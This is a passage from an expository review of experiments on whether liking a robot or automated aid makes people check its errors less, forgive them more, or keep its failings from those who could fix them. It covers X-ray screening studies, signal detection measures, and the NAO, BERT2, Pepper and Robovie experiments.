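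But a crew can know about a fault without reporting it to someone who can correct the design. When the stakes are high, the crew needs the robot working today, and taping the claw is faster than writing to the manufacturer. If the crew then says nothing, every other crew with that model still has the same weak claw. Carpenter treats such improvised fixes and Jed's committee work as two ways users shape a technology. The difference matters a lot to a manufacturer, because only the committee passes the information on. Like the shoebox on the stairs, the tape on the claw leaves the manufacturer uninformed, and danger to life may make such quick fixes more likely.

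Neither Sung and colleagues nor Carpenter compared what people told them with a log of what the robots had done, such as how often a Roomba got stuck or a military robot lost its signal. Without such a log, it is unclear whether an owner who mentioned two failures saw only two or forgot many others.

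## Whether liking a machine makes people check it less

In an experiment, the researcher can decide beforehand which of a machine's answers will be wrong. This gives a record of the machine's errors, which the interviews with Roomba owners and bomb-disposal crews lacked. In three experiments with simulated X-ray screening, people who liked an automated aid relied on it more, although in two of the experiments this was mainly near the start. It is less clear that they missed more of its errors, because most researchers have measured how much people followed a machine's advice, and a person can follow advice often and still catch the bad advice.

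### Three routes to trust

Lee and See describe three ways people come to trust an automated system. An airport screener whose employer has just installed a program that looks for weapons in X-ray images of bags might come to trust it in any of these ways. On the analytic route, the screener reasons from evidence, such as the program having been right about 45 of the last 50 bags. On the analogical route, the screener goes by what kind of thing the program is and what others say about it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms happened counteracted the delay. On the affective route, the screener goes by feeling, and is at ease when the program behaves as expected and uneasy when it does not.

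Lee and See think the affective route is the most powerful. In their model, feelings influence analysis more than the reverse, and trust affects which information people look for and how they interpret it. Part of their evidence comes from outside automation. In one gambling experiment they cite, healthy people's skin showed signs of stress before risky choices, and they began to avoid those choices before they recognised them as risky. This is good evidence that feelings guide decisions, but it doesn't show what a screener who likes a program will do.

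The screener may recheck fewer bags. Suppose the program is wrong about 10 of every 200 bags. A screener who rechecks half of them will find about five errors, and one who rechecks a tenth will find about one. A single error is easier to forget than five, even though the error rate among rechecked bags is the same. Lee and See note that people may monitor a highly trusted system less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

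Alternatively, the screener may look at every bag as carefully as before but accept the program's judgment when the image is unclear. A dark shape beside a hairdryer might be a knife or a comb. If the program has marked the bag safe, a screener who likes the program may decide it is a comb.

Feelings can also make people check more. Lee and See quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sounds and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable when those signs were no longer available after the switch to computers. Someone that familiar with a machine may sense a fault before an alarm goes off.

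Some researchers measure affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond, separately from cognitive trust, which rests on evidence of ability. In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, Zieger, Dong and colleagues (2023) had 48 students write for 12 minutes about a happy, infuriating or neutral memory and then use a driving simulator. Small humanoid robots told them about hazards ahead. One robot was always right, and the other was wrong a third of the time. The researchers concluded that affective trust was higher only when the driver was happy and the robot was reliable, and they found no significant difference in cognitive trust. The result is tentative because each mood group had only 16 students, but it suggests that a good mood alone does not make people warm to a machine that is often wrong.

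### Film clips and a fictitious scanner

In *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, Merritt (2011) tried to change people's feelings before they used the machine. Participants watched video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then screened X-ray images with the help of a fictitious automated aid. At five points, Merritt measured how much they trusted, liked and relied on the aid, and how accurate they thought the aid and they themselves were. Merritt then used a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, to estimate how strongly each of these measures predicted the others, while accounting for mood and people's general tendency to trust machines.

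Happier participants trusted and liked the aid more throughout the task. Early on, only liking significantly predicted reliance on the aid. Later, trust predicted it. Participants' beliefs about the aid's accuracy and their own never had a significant direct effect on reliance.

Perceived accuracy can affect reliance through trust even when its direct effect is zero. A person who thinks an aid is accurate may trust it for that reason, and then rely on it because they trust it. So the result does not show that participants ignored how well the aid seemed to work.

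The clips came first, so the aid's performance cannot explain why happier people liked it more. The evidence that liking then increased reliance is weaker. Merritt did not vary liking separately from mood, and cheerful people may be less inclined to overrule a machine whether or not they like it.

How often people rely on an aid also doesn't reliably show how many of its faults they miss. Suppose an aid is wrong about 15 of 100 bags, and two screeners each accept its verdict on 90 bags and overrule it on ten. The first overrules ten of its errors, so she misses five and makes 95 correct decisions. The second overrules ten correct verdicts, so he misses all 15 errors and makes only 75 correct decisions.

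More reliance can be an improvement. Lee and See mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of their benefits. Merritt suggests that liking may be key to appropriate reliance on a new system, and that putting people in a good mood could increase it. This is sensible advice for a manufacturer whose aid performs better than its users do, but the same technique would make people rely more on a bad aid.

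### A rival adviser and a null result

*Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, a later study by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, used the same kind of task. Participants received advice at the same time from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and the two sometimes conflicted. Many participants ignored both. Among those who used advice, people who liked the aid more than the supposed person relied on it relatively more, but only in the first half of the task. In the second half, neither relative liking nor relative trust significantly predicted which adviser they followed.

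Both experiments found a link between liking and reliance at the beginning, when people know little about how well the machine works. If experience replaces first impressions, such as a participant's liking for a scanner program, the problem should be worst with new machines and fade as people see more results. But this may not hold for affection that has grown over months of ownership, such as an owner's attachment to a vacuum, because it comes partly from the same experience that is supposed to correct first impressions.

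Mood itself may affect trust in machines less than Merritt's experiment suggested. The five experiments in *Feeling and believing* (2005) gave good reason to expect some effect, since happiness and gratitude increased trust in unrelated situations and anger reduced it. But *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (Shirase, 2026), a dissertation Merritt supervised at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, examined happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear and found no significant relationship between people's emotions and their trust in an X-ray screening aid or reliance on it. The study did induce some emotional states, so a complete failure to change people's mood does not explain the result.

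Shirase's finding is evidence against the idea that any pleasant feeling makes people rely on a machine. It is weaker evidence about affection, because a mood left over from something else is different from a feeling about the machine. A man who has just watched a comedy may be cheerful while using a machine without being fond of it.

Shirase also found that a stable tendency to trust machines strongly predicted how much people trusted the aid at first. This tendency could produce a link between liking and reliance even if neither caused the other, since people who are comfortable with machines will probably both like a new one and follow its advice. Merritt's 2011 model accounted for this tendency, but a simple correlation between fondness and missed faults would not.

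### Faults also change feelings

Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, tested whether faults make people like a machine less. In an online game, 54 people worked with a virtual robot to move boxes out of a house before time ran out. Some boxes were so heavy that the player and the robot had to carry them together. Everyone played twice, and in the second game the robot failed to do its job properly for half the players. After the failures, these players trusted the robot less, liked it less and became less dependable partners to it. They had only just started working with it, unlike the Roomba owners who rearranged their homes for theirs.

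A correlation between liking a machine and missing its errors can appear even if liking has no effect on how carefully people check. People who happen to catch more errors will end up liking the machine less, because they have seen it fail more often.

People can also adjust their checking quickly when a fault is obvious. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 drivers in a simulated self-driving car and let them watch YouTube. In one drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers monitored the driving more as soon as the failure began and less as soon as it ended. Their reported trust also fell immediately but recovered more slowly, so for a while they trusted the car less without watching it more closely.

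Ebinger and colleagues also note that earlier driving studies disagree about whether trust predicts monitoring. If trust does not reliably predict how much people check a machine, liking may not either, and this experiment did not measure liking. Almost anyone would notice a car swerving into the next lane, whereas a false statement in the middle of an AI assistant's fluent answer does not startle the user in that way.

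### An experiment that counted the errors people caught

Research on newer AI systems often does not measure whether people detect errors. For example, *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems* (2026) tests a model in which affective trust leads to an intention to rely on automated advice. Someone may intend to rely on an assistant and still read each answer carefully, so the number of errors people miss cannot be inferred from their intentions.

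*The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, Drzakowski's 2005 master's thesis at Michigan State University, did measure this. The 253 students had 20 minutes to screen as many bags as they could for guns and knives, and 30 per cent of the bags contained a weapon. An "Automatic Weapons Detector" indicated whether a bag contained a weapon, but the student made the final decision. The detector was right 85 per cent of the time for some students and 65 per cent for others. Students who could choose when to use it used it on few bags, so Drzakowski made it run on every bag for about half of the students.

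The thesis measured error detection as the share of the detector's wrong verdicts that a student correctly overruled. Afterwards the students rated statements such as "I liked using the AWD" and "I wish the AWD had never been created". Among the 123 students for whom the detector ran on every bag, those who liked it more tended to overrule fewer of its errors, with a correlation of −0.38 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Among the 129 who could choose whether to use it, those who liked it more tended to use it more often, with a correlation of 0.61.

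The correlation of −0.38 is consistent with liking making people check less, but it could also have arisen because catching errors lowered students' opinion of the detector. Their trust ratings fit this second explanation. Students rated their trust in the detector before and after the task, and only the later rating was significantly related to the errors they caught, with a standardised coefficient of −0.36, close to the figure for liking. This isn't conclusive, since the first rating followed only a one-minute demonstration and may have been little more than a guess.

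The detector's quality could also explain part of the result, since students with the 65 per cent version had more reason both to dislike it and to doubt its verdicts.

Drzakowski also tried to replicate Reeves and Nass's 1996 finding that calling a computer a "teammate" made people like it more. Success would have created some liking before the task, which would have helped with both problems. Some students read instructions that called the detector "your automated assistant", and the others read its ordinary name. The label had no significant effect on liking, which averaged 3.04 out of 5 for the assistant and 2.87 for the detector. Like the name "Steve" for the stapler, the label was chosen by somebody else and had little effect.

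Students caught more of the detector's errors in simple images than in cluttered ones, where other objects hid or overlapped the weapon. The relationship between liking the detector and catching its errors was strongest for the most difficult images. People may rely on their feelings about the detector only when they can't tell for themselves whether an image contains a weapon. If so, users who like a machine would be most likely to miss its subtle faults, which are also the faults its developers are most likely to have missed.

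### Seeing fewer faults or calling fewer things faults

A student who overruled few of the detector's errors may have missed them, or may have had doubts and accepted the detector's verdict anyway. Signal detection theory can separate the two explanations, but it also requires knowing how often the student overruled the detector when it was right.

Suppose an AI assistant gives a user 200 answers, half of which contain an error, and the user marks each one as faulty or fine. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty answers that the user marks as faulty. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound answers that the user wrongly marks as faulty. The theory assumes that every answer arouses some degree of suspicion, that faulty answers arouse more on average, and that suspicion varies around each average in a bell curve. The user calls an answer faulty when suspicion passes a certain cutoff.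 Two formulas then describe the user:

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]**

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the two averages and shows how well the user can tell faulty answers from sound ones. The second, c, is the position of the cutoff. It is zero when the cutoff lies halfway between the averages, and positive when the user is reluctant to call anything a fault.

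The table shows three invented users.

| User | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Fond, with a higher threshold | 0.69 | 0.07 | 1.97 | 0.49 |
| Fond, with poorer detection | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Both fond users miss 31 of the 100 faulty answers, and the neutral user misses 16. The fond users miss errors for different reasons, which a count of missed errors alone would not show. The one with the higher threshold can tell good answers from bad almost exactly as well as the neutral user but objects less, marking only 7 sound answers as faulty. The other has trouble telling good answers from bad, and so marks 31 sound answers as faulty.

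The developer would need to respond differently to each. Asking the first fond user to flag anything even slightly doubtful would bring in many of the missing reports, along with a few more false alarms. Asking the second to do the same would bring in many mistaken complaints. That user needs more time, better information or a reason to pay attention.

Drzakowski measured errors caught as a hit rate and did not calculate d′ or c. A student who searched every bag would have overruled the detector every time it wrongly called a bag safe, without looking at a single image. The scoring encouraged some of this. Finding a weapon earned 100 points and missing one lost 100, while clearing a harmless bag earned 25 and searching one lost 25. Searching therefore earned more points on average whenever the chance of a weapon was above one in five. The students who disliked the detector may have been better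 at spotting its errors, or just more willing to overrule it.

Even a higher threshold need not come from fondness. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best value of c is ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ d′, where ln is the natural logarithm and p is the share of answers that are faulty. For a user with a d′ of about 2, the best c is 0 when half the answers are faulty and 0.49 when about 28 per cent are. The first fond user in the table would therefore be acting sensibly if the assistant's past answers had given good reason to expect errors in about 28 per cent of cases. That would be trust based on a track record, and a neutral user with the same expectation should set the same threshold.

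## Whether people forgive the errors of a likeable robot

Dropping an egg is an obvious error, unlike the wrong verdicts on cluttered X-ray images that Drzakowski's students could overlook. When a fault is this obvious, fondness can only affect whether people then blame the robot and whether they think the fault is worth mentioning. In some experiments, people liked a faulty robot more than a flawless one, or preferred a clumsy but apologetic robot to an efficient, silent one. Errors still tended to lower trust, and a robot's charm did not reliably prevent this.

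### A faulty robot that people liked

In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) introduced 45 people, mostly university students, to NAO, a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden researcher. NAO asked each person ten questions and then gave them ten small tasks with LEGO bricks. It made no mistakes with 24 people, but made eight in about 12 minutes with each of the other 21. It interrupted an answer, said one sentence six times, went silent for 15 seconds and repeatedly failed to grasp an object that the person was holding out. It also told people to throw three LEGO blocks on the floor. In the 19 sessions with usable video, everyone put the blocks on the floor, though two people bent down to place them there while the other 17 threw them.

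On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the faulty robot an average of 4.30 for likeability and the flawless one 3.93. For intelligence, the averages were 3.33 and 3.23, a difference small enough to be chance. The likeability difference could also be chance. A gap that large would turn up about 4 per cent of the time even if errors made no difference, and the researchers compared the groups on three such scales, which made a chance result more likely. However, they had predicted that people would like the faulty robot more, and they cite two earlier experiments with similar results.

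Mirnig and colleagues attribute the liking for the faulty robot to the pratfall effect, which Aronson and colleagues described in 1966. A mistake can make a person more attractive, perhaps because very able people otherwise seem distant and a blunder makes them seem more human. If that were the explanation here, participants should have rated the faulty robot as more human-like than the flawless one, but they rated it slightly less so (1.97 against 2.33, not a significant difference). Amusement may be a simpler explanation. People often smiled or laughed at the errors, most of them had never dealt with a robot before, and the outcome of the LEGO task had no consequences.

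The intelligence rating probably held up because the errors had little to do with the tasks. In an experiment by Ragni and colleagues, which Mirnig and colleagues cite, a robot competed against people at reasoning and memory tasks. When the robot made errors, people enjoyed the session more but did worse at the tasks, and they rated the robot as less intelligent, less competent and less reliable.

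The closing interviews with NAO's participants give a rough idea of how many people mention a fault they have seen. All 21 who met the faulty robot either reacted visibly to an error or mentioned one afterwards. But when a researcher asked whether they had noticed anything special, only 12 brought up the mistakes. When the researcher asked what they would change, seven named the faulty behaviour. We can't tell from these figures how much fondness contributed, because those who said nothing may have assumed that the researchers already knew, and nobody met a faulty robot that was hard to like. One person thought the mistake was their own, and a fault can go unreported when people blame themselves for it.

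### The robot that apologised for dropping an egg

In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) asked people to choose a kitchen assistant from three versions of BERT2, a humanoid robot that can change its facial expression. At the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, participants aged 22 to 72 stood beside the robot while it handed them polystyrene eggs and a container of salt for a pretend omelette. Each person worked with all three versions, in varying order, and a cap on the robot's head showed whether it was BERT A, B or C.

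BERT A was silent and dropped nothing. BERT B was also silent, but it dropped an egg and then tried again with its palm facing up. BERT C dropped an egg and tried again in the same way, but it could talk. It asked whether the person was ready for each item, and after dropping the egg it put on an exaggerated sad look and said it was sorry and would try something different.

| | BERT A: silent, no drop | BERT B: silent, dropped an egg | BERT C: talked, dropped an egg, apologised |
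|---|---|---|---|
| People who chose it for the job | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.76 |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 2.57 | 2.00 | 2.66 |
| Average frustration (1 to 5) | 2.52 | 2.80 | 2.23 |

Fifteen of the 21 people chose the talking robot, BERT C, although working with it took about 50 per cent longer. All six who chose BERT A said it was more robust. The majority for C is not decisive, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time if everyone had tossed a coin between A and C. People trusted both A and C significantly more than B. Trust in A and C did not differ significantly, but 21 people are too few to show that it was equal.

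The experiment cannot show whether the apology restored the trust lost when the robot dropped the egg, because it did not include a talking robot that dropped nothing. The three averages would be the same if dropping an egg always lowered trust by 0.57 points, whether or not the robot apologised, and talking always raised it by 0.66. In that case, participants would not have forgiven the error, and a talking robot that dropped nothing would have scored 3.23.

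Speech, apology and facial expression also varied together, so it is impossible to tell which of them people liked. Many of the reasons participants gave were practical. One said that the robot's speech "stopped me wondering what was happening next" and that the silent versions left people nervous about when to hold out a hand. A person could want that information without feeling any warmth towards the robot. Other reactions were plainly emotional. At least six people reacted visibly to the apology and the sad face, three seemed to copy the expression, and one recalled feeling sympathy and going "awww!"

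Some of the best evidence of tolerance comes from an unplanned fault in Hamacher and colleagues' experiment. The talking robot failed to understand speech in at least nine of the 21 sessions, and more than a third of the participants were visibly irritated. One man had to say "yes" four times before it let go of the egg. He still liked being able to talk to it, because he felt that this gave him a chance to correct something. The researchers left out two other volunteers whose robot malfunctioned so badly that they could not finish the task. This was reasonable, but it removed the two people with most to complain about, so the results cover only less serious faults.

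At the end of its session, the talking robot asked each person whether it had done well and whether it had got the job. At least nine people seemed not to know how to answer. One man said that "no" felt appropriate, "but I felt really bad saying it". He also remembered the robot looking sad when he turned it down, although its expression did not change at that point. Another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" on a notepad and underlined "blackmail".

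One woman first answered "maybe", but the robot understood only "yes" and "no". She said "yes", then gave the job to BERT A on the questionnaire. Hamacher and colleagues take this as a sign that people may lie to a robot to spare its feelings. They may be right, but she complained in the interview that she couldn't say anything else. The order of the robots also varied, and the researchers acknowledge that some people had to answer before they had met every candidate. Those people could have said "yes" honestly and changed their minds later.

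Even if she did lie to the robot, she told the truth on the questionnaire, which went to the people who could act on it. A manufacturer that collected opinions only through the robot's question would have recorded her as satisfied.

### Trust in Pepper after its errors

BERT2 made one planned mistake, apologised and then handed over the eggs successfully. In a more recent experiment, a charming commercial humanoid robot called Pepper kept making mistakes. The experiment, reported in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), measured people's trust, decisions, brain activity and levels of oxytocin, a hormone that popular accounts associate with love and bonding.

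In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening to half of them, but stayed motionless and gave none of these cues with the rest. In each of three rounds, the man chatted with Pepper, chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and ranked five paintings. Pepper argued for a different survival item and criticised the ranking, and the man could change his mind. Its remarks made sense in the first two rounds, but in the last it interrupted, changed the subject, gave illogical reasons and asked the man to repeat himself.

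Trust fell sharply for both versions of the robot, and people did not appear to forgive the expressive one more readily. Pepper's influence, meaning how often people changed a decision to match its suggestion, fell by more than half. Members of the team write in an article for general readers, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive.

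Published accounts differ on whether the robot's expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* states that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. According to Drexel University, reported trust fell for both robots, but the loss affected what people did only with the expressive one. The summary of the scientific paper states that expressiveness amplified the effects of errors, but the details it gives are mainly about brain activity and hormones. The loss of trust in both versions is therefore much better established than an extra loss for the expressive one.

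Surprisingly, the hormone oxytocin rose when Pepper made errors, and among men who met the expressive version, those with more oxytocin during the errors trusted the robot less and followed its advice less often. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that the rise in oxytocin reflected suspicion, not affection. The expressive robot's errors also increased activity in two regions at the front of the brain, one that responds to broken expectations and one that people use to work out what others intend. The motionless robot's errors did not produce this pattern. The researchers interpret this to mean that people treated the motionless robot's errors as malfunctions and the expressive robot's errors as bad behaviour.

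This interpretation is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the data. The analysis that linked brain activity to oxytocin, oxytocin to trust and trust to decisions was exploratory, and correlations do not show that each step caused the next. Pepper's errors were also failures of manners. People may react to an expressive robot's interruption as they would to a rude person's, but treat the same robot's flat battery as a technical fault.

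The order of the rounds is another problem. In the sequence that Drexel University describes, the errors always came last, when the men had been talking to a robot for a long time and may have been tired of it. Topoglu and colleagues ran further checks that varied the order and found only weak support for the link between oxytocin and distrust, although the result was in the same direction.

The fall in Pepper's influence is encouraging for human oversight. When the robot's arguments stopped making sense, people rightly followed them less, despite its friendly manner. But the participants were unlikely to have become attached to Pepper after only two pleasant rounds. They were also all young men, and the team plans to test women, other cultures and other robots.

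### A polite robot that fetched the wrong cube

Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, tested whether politeness, rather than gestures or eye contact, would lead people to forgive a robot's errors. They used two robots that looked nothing like people. Thirty engineering students stacked coloured cubes that a robot arm brought them. Another 29 used a wheeled robot to collect the letters of a word from three rooms in a maze, which they watched through the robot's camera.

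Each student met four versions of one robot arm, each either polite or strict and either correct or faulty. The politeness appeared only on a screen. The polite version introduced itself, let the student choose which cube to fetch next, and ended with thanks. The strict version told the student how to arrange the cubes and brought them in its own order. The table gives the median trust rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

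| | Robot arm | Wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Polite and correct | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Strict and correct | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Strict and faulty | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| Polite and faulty | 1.25 | 4.00 |

With the arm, errors mattered most, and students enjoyed the faulty versions less and were less satisfied with them. The polite, faulty arm had the lowest ratings, though not significantly lower than the strict, faulty one. With the wheeled robot, students clearly preferred the version that was both polite and correct, and rated the other three about the same. Kumar and colleagues write that in both tasks students rated a correct but strict robot above a polite one that made errors. Their figures for the wheeled robot do not support this, since the two versions had the same median for trust and satisfaction and the differences were not significant. Still, politeness did not clearly improve the ratings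 of a faulty robot in either task.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that courtesy raised expectations that the arm then failed to meet. But the polite and strict arms also made different errors. The faulty polite arm brought a red cube when a student pressed the button for a black one. The faulty strict arm brought the cubes in an awkward order, but the student had not asked for any particular cube. Ignoring a direct request is a more blatant fault than choosing a poor order, so students may instead have marked the polite arm down for a worse error. Several of their comments fit this explanation. One student wrote that the robot went to the green room when the red button was pressed, and another said that this version was the one that made you lose trust.

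The errors also seem to have changed how polite the arm appeared. When students picked the least polite of its four versions, half chose the strict, faulty one. Another 43 per cent chose the polite, faulty one, even though it had greeted them, offered them a choice and thanked them at the end. Apparently many of them thought it was rude to offer someone a choice and then ignore it.

### What makes people more or less forgiving

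In *Social Robots and Performance Errors*, Rothstein, de Visser and colleagues (2022) found that more empathetic men lost about twice as much trust in a robot after it made errors as less empathetic men did. Fifty men talked to the robot, Pepper, twice, and in the second session it misheard them or answered with nonsense. Before the errors, men who scored high on an empathy questionnaire trusted Pepper about as much as those who scored low, with averages of 4.56 and 4.61. Afterwards, the high scorers averaged 2.94 and the low scorers 3.82.

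The errors came second for everyone, so boredom could explain part of the overall fall. To explain the gap between the groups, it would have to affect empathetic people more. Rothstein and colleagues also divided the men at the middle score, so two men with nearly the same score could be treated as different types. Their study and the 2026 Pepper experiment share several researchers and a grant, and each had 50 male participants. Some men may have taken part in both, so the two results should not count as fully independent evidence.

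Forgiveness may also depend on how serious an error's consequences are and who suffers them. Gideoni, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2022), in *Is it personal?*, point out that earlier studies in which people liked faulty robots had used errors with no real consequences for the participants. They tried to add such consequences in three experiments, with 132 people in total, in which a robot arm helped to sort laundry. In one, people brought clothes from home, and the arm threw an item on the floor or into a rubbish bin. In another, people received money in advance and lost some of it when the work took too long, while the arm moved slowly, got stuck and dropped a bottle. In the last, the robot misgendered either the participant or the experimenter.

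Damage to belongings and loss of money lowered trust compared with a session without failures, but did not consistently lower how much people liked the robot or how willing they were to use it again. It made no difference whether the robot misgendered the participant or the experimenter. People who have seen a robot put a shirt in the bin can apparently trust it less without liking it less, so a company that asks customers only whether they like the product is likely to miss the loss of trust.

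Gideoni and colleagues found mixed evidence that people forgive a serious error less readily than a trivial one. They cite a study by Rossi and colleagues in which distrust grew with the severity of the error, but its participants read a storyboard instead of meeting a robot. Van Waveren and colleagues found that failures reduced trust, but they found no significant relationship between trust and severity, possibly because none of the failures they tested had lasting effects. Ethics committees do not allow researchers to let a robot do real harm, so the experimental evidence will probably remain mostly about errors that are easy to forgive.

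People can be lenient towards a machine without feeling affection for it. In three studies, Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, found that people responded more favourably after the same error when the system was called "AI" than when it was called an "algorithm". They attribute this to people expecting an algorithm to follow fixed rules and so repeat its mistake, while thinking of AI as something that learns. The studies did not examine reporting, but this leniency could affect it, because a person who believes that a system will learn from its error has less reason to report the error. That belief may be false, since a system described as AI does not necessarily learn from each mistake it makes in use.

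Apologies have worked better than politeness, perhaps because they respond to a particular error. In an online survey by Lee and colleagues, which Mirnig and colleagues summarise, a service robot's mistake made people think much less of both the robot and the service. When the robot apologised, people found it more competent, liked it more and felt closer to it. When it offered compensation, such as a refund, they were more satisfied with the service but hesitated to use the robot again. But apologies do not always help. Kumar and colleagues cite one study in which people responded better to a robot that politely acknowledged its mistake, and another in which they preferred a robot that ignored its errors.

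Some of the disagreement may come from how human the machine seems. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, cites an experiment by Kim and Song in which human-like agents restored trust better when they took the blame for a mistake, while machine-like agents did better when they blamed something outside themselves. In *Robots who goof*, Thomas reports a University of Michigan experiment on virtual box-handling robots, in which the effects of apologies, denials, explanations and promises often depended on how the robot looked.

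*Who's Sorry Now* also discusses the objection that a chatbot cannot really apologise, since an apology requires beliefs and intentions that a chatbot arguably lacks. For fault reporting, the user's response to the apology matters more than whether it is genuine. The same study cites research in which people rated systems as more intelligent and likeable when their apologies took full blame and expressed empathy. Such an apology assigns the blame correctly, which should help a fault through the blaming step, but it may also make the matter feel settled. A user who points out an error to a chatbot and gets a gracious apology may feel that the complaint has reached someone, even if nobody at the company reads the conversation.

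### Why liking can survive a loss of trust

Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments comes from researchers asking people different questions. Mirnig and colleagues asked whether people liked the robot, and Hamacher and colleagues asked which one they would choose. The Pepper researchers asked about trust and watched whether people took the robot's advice. If a talking robot that carries drinks in a care home spilled one every week, a resident might find its apologies endearing, refuse to let it carry hot tea, blame the carpet for the spills, and still tell a nurse about them. Another resident might dislike the robot and blame it for everything, but never report a spill. The care home could not predict from the residents' liking or trust which of them would report the next one.

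Having another robot for comparison also affects how people judge a faulty one. Each person in the NAO experiment met only one version, so those with the faulty robot had nothing to compare it with and could simply enjoy it. Kumar's students met a correct arm and a faulty one in the same session, which made the faulty one look worse. Owners are usually more like the NAO participants. Someone with one robot vacuum does not know how well a flawless one would clean, so owners may be more lenient than people in experiments that put good and bad machines side by side.

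Distrust may also make up for some of the reports lost to fondness. The resident who no longer trusts the robot with tea will probably notice more of its spills, even if pity makes each one seem less worth mentioning. None of these experiments can show which effect is larger, because none measured whether people reported a fault to someone who could fix it.

An expressive robot may also change what people think they are reporting. Mirnig and colleagues describe an experiment by Short and colleagues in which a robot sometimes cheated at rock-paper-scissors. When it announced a different result from the hand it had played, people thought it was malfunctioning. When it changed its hand after seeing theirs, they thought it was cheating on purpose. Both behaviours were deliberate parts of the experiment, but only the first looked like a fault for an engineer to fix. Similarly, people may call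 an expressive robot rude if it keeps interrupting them, but if a motionless box did the same, they might complain that the microphone cuts people off. The angry owner may well complain more, but "it's rude" is much less useful to the manufacturer than a description of the fault, and whoever reads the complaint may treat it as a matter of taste.

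## Whether people keep a robot's failings from others

If a care-home resident sees a robot spill tea, blames the robot and thinks the spill is worth mentioning, it still goes unreported unless the resident tells somebody. In one experiment, a sociable robot confided a failing to people, and more than half of them kept it from the researcher who asked them about it. This is fairly direct evidence that a machine's manner can stop people from reporting a failing they know about, although affection may have little to do with it. A better-known finding is that people rate a computer more kindly when the computer itself asks for the rating, but this effect disappeared when a researcher repeated the experiment with more people.

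### A robot that asked people to keep a secret

In *Will People Keep the Secret of a Humanoid Robot?* (Kahn et al., 2015), 81 adults spent 20 minutes with a guide on a laboratory tour. The guide was either a human or a humanoid robot called Robovie, which behaved in a highly social way or a more rudimentary one. Every guide shared a secret and asked the visitor to keep it. Robovie's secret was what the researchers call a "personal" (robot) failing. The experimenter later asked the visitor directly about the secret, with the robot present.

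| Guide | Visitors who kept the secret | Number, if the groups were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Human, highly social | 67% | 18 of 27 |
| Robot, highly social | 59% | 16 of 27 |
| Robot, rudimentary | 11% | 3 of 27 |

Robovie asked for secrecy in both versions, so the request alone does not explain why people kept quiet. The robot's behavior during the tour changed what they were willing to tell the experimenter. If the groups were equal in size, the gap of 48 percentage points between the two versions is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 70 points.

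The evidence that people keep a robot's secret as often as a human's is weaker. Kahn and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but groups of 27 are too small to show that the two rates are equal. The results are compatible with people keeping the robot's secret anywhere from 33 percentage points less often than the human's to 18 points more often.

About 41 per cent of people told of the highly social robot's failing, compared with 89 per cent for the rudimentary robot. These shares correspond to the last step in the formula for expected reports. If all the earlier steps went equally well for both robots, an engineer who relied on these visitors would hear about the social robot's failing less than half as often. This difference is bigger than the one assumed for the last step in the invented example of neutral and fond users.

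Most machines, however, do not ask for secrecy, so an owner who doesn't report that a robot vacuum fell downstairs is not keeping a promise to it. Robovie was also present when the experimenter asked, so telling the truth meant revealing its secret in front of it. Both conditions made silence more likely than it would be for someone filling in a complaint form at home. But the experimenter also asked directly, which most manufacturers never do, and that made silence less likely.

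The failing may have been harmless. "Personal" suggests an embarrassing weakness more than a hazard such as a faulty brake, and a visitor who keeps quiet about one hurts nobody. The same visitor might report at once an arm that sometimes swings without warning. Visitors could also reasonably have assumed that the experimenter already knew what was wrong with the laboratory's own robot, as some of the people who met the faulty NAO may have done, and this would have given them little reason to report it.

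The experiment also does not isolate affection. A more sociable robot is probably easier to like, but people may also be more likely to feel they owe it something, or it may simply have made the request more convincingly. Two thirds of the visitors with a human guide kept the guide's secret after knowing them for only about 20 minutes. People often keep a stranger's secret out of ordinary decency, and perhaps the visitors did the same for a robot that behaved enough like a person.

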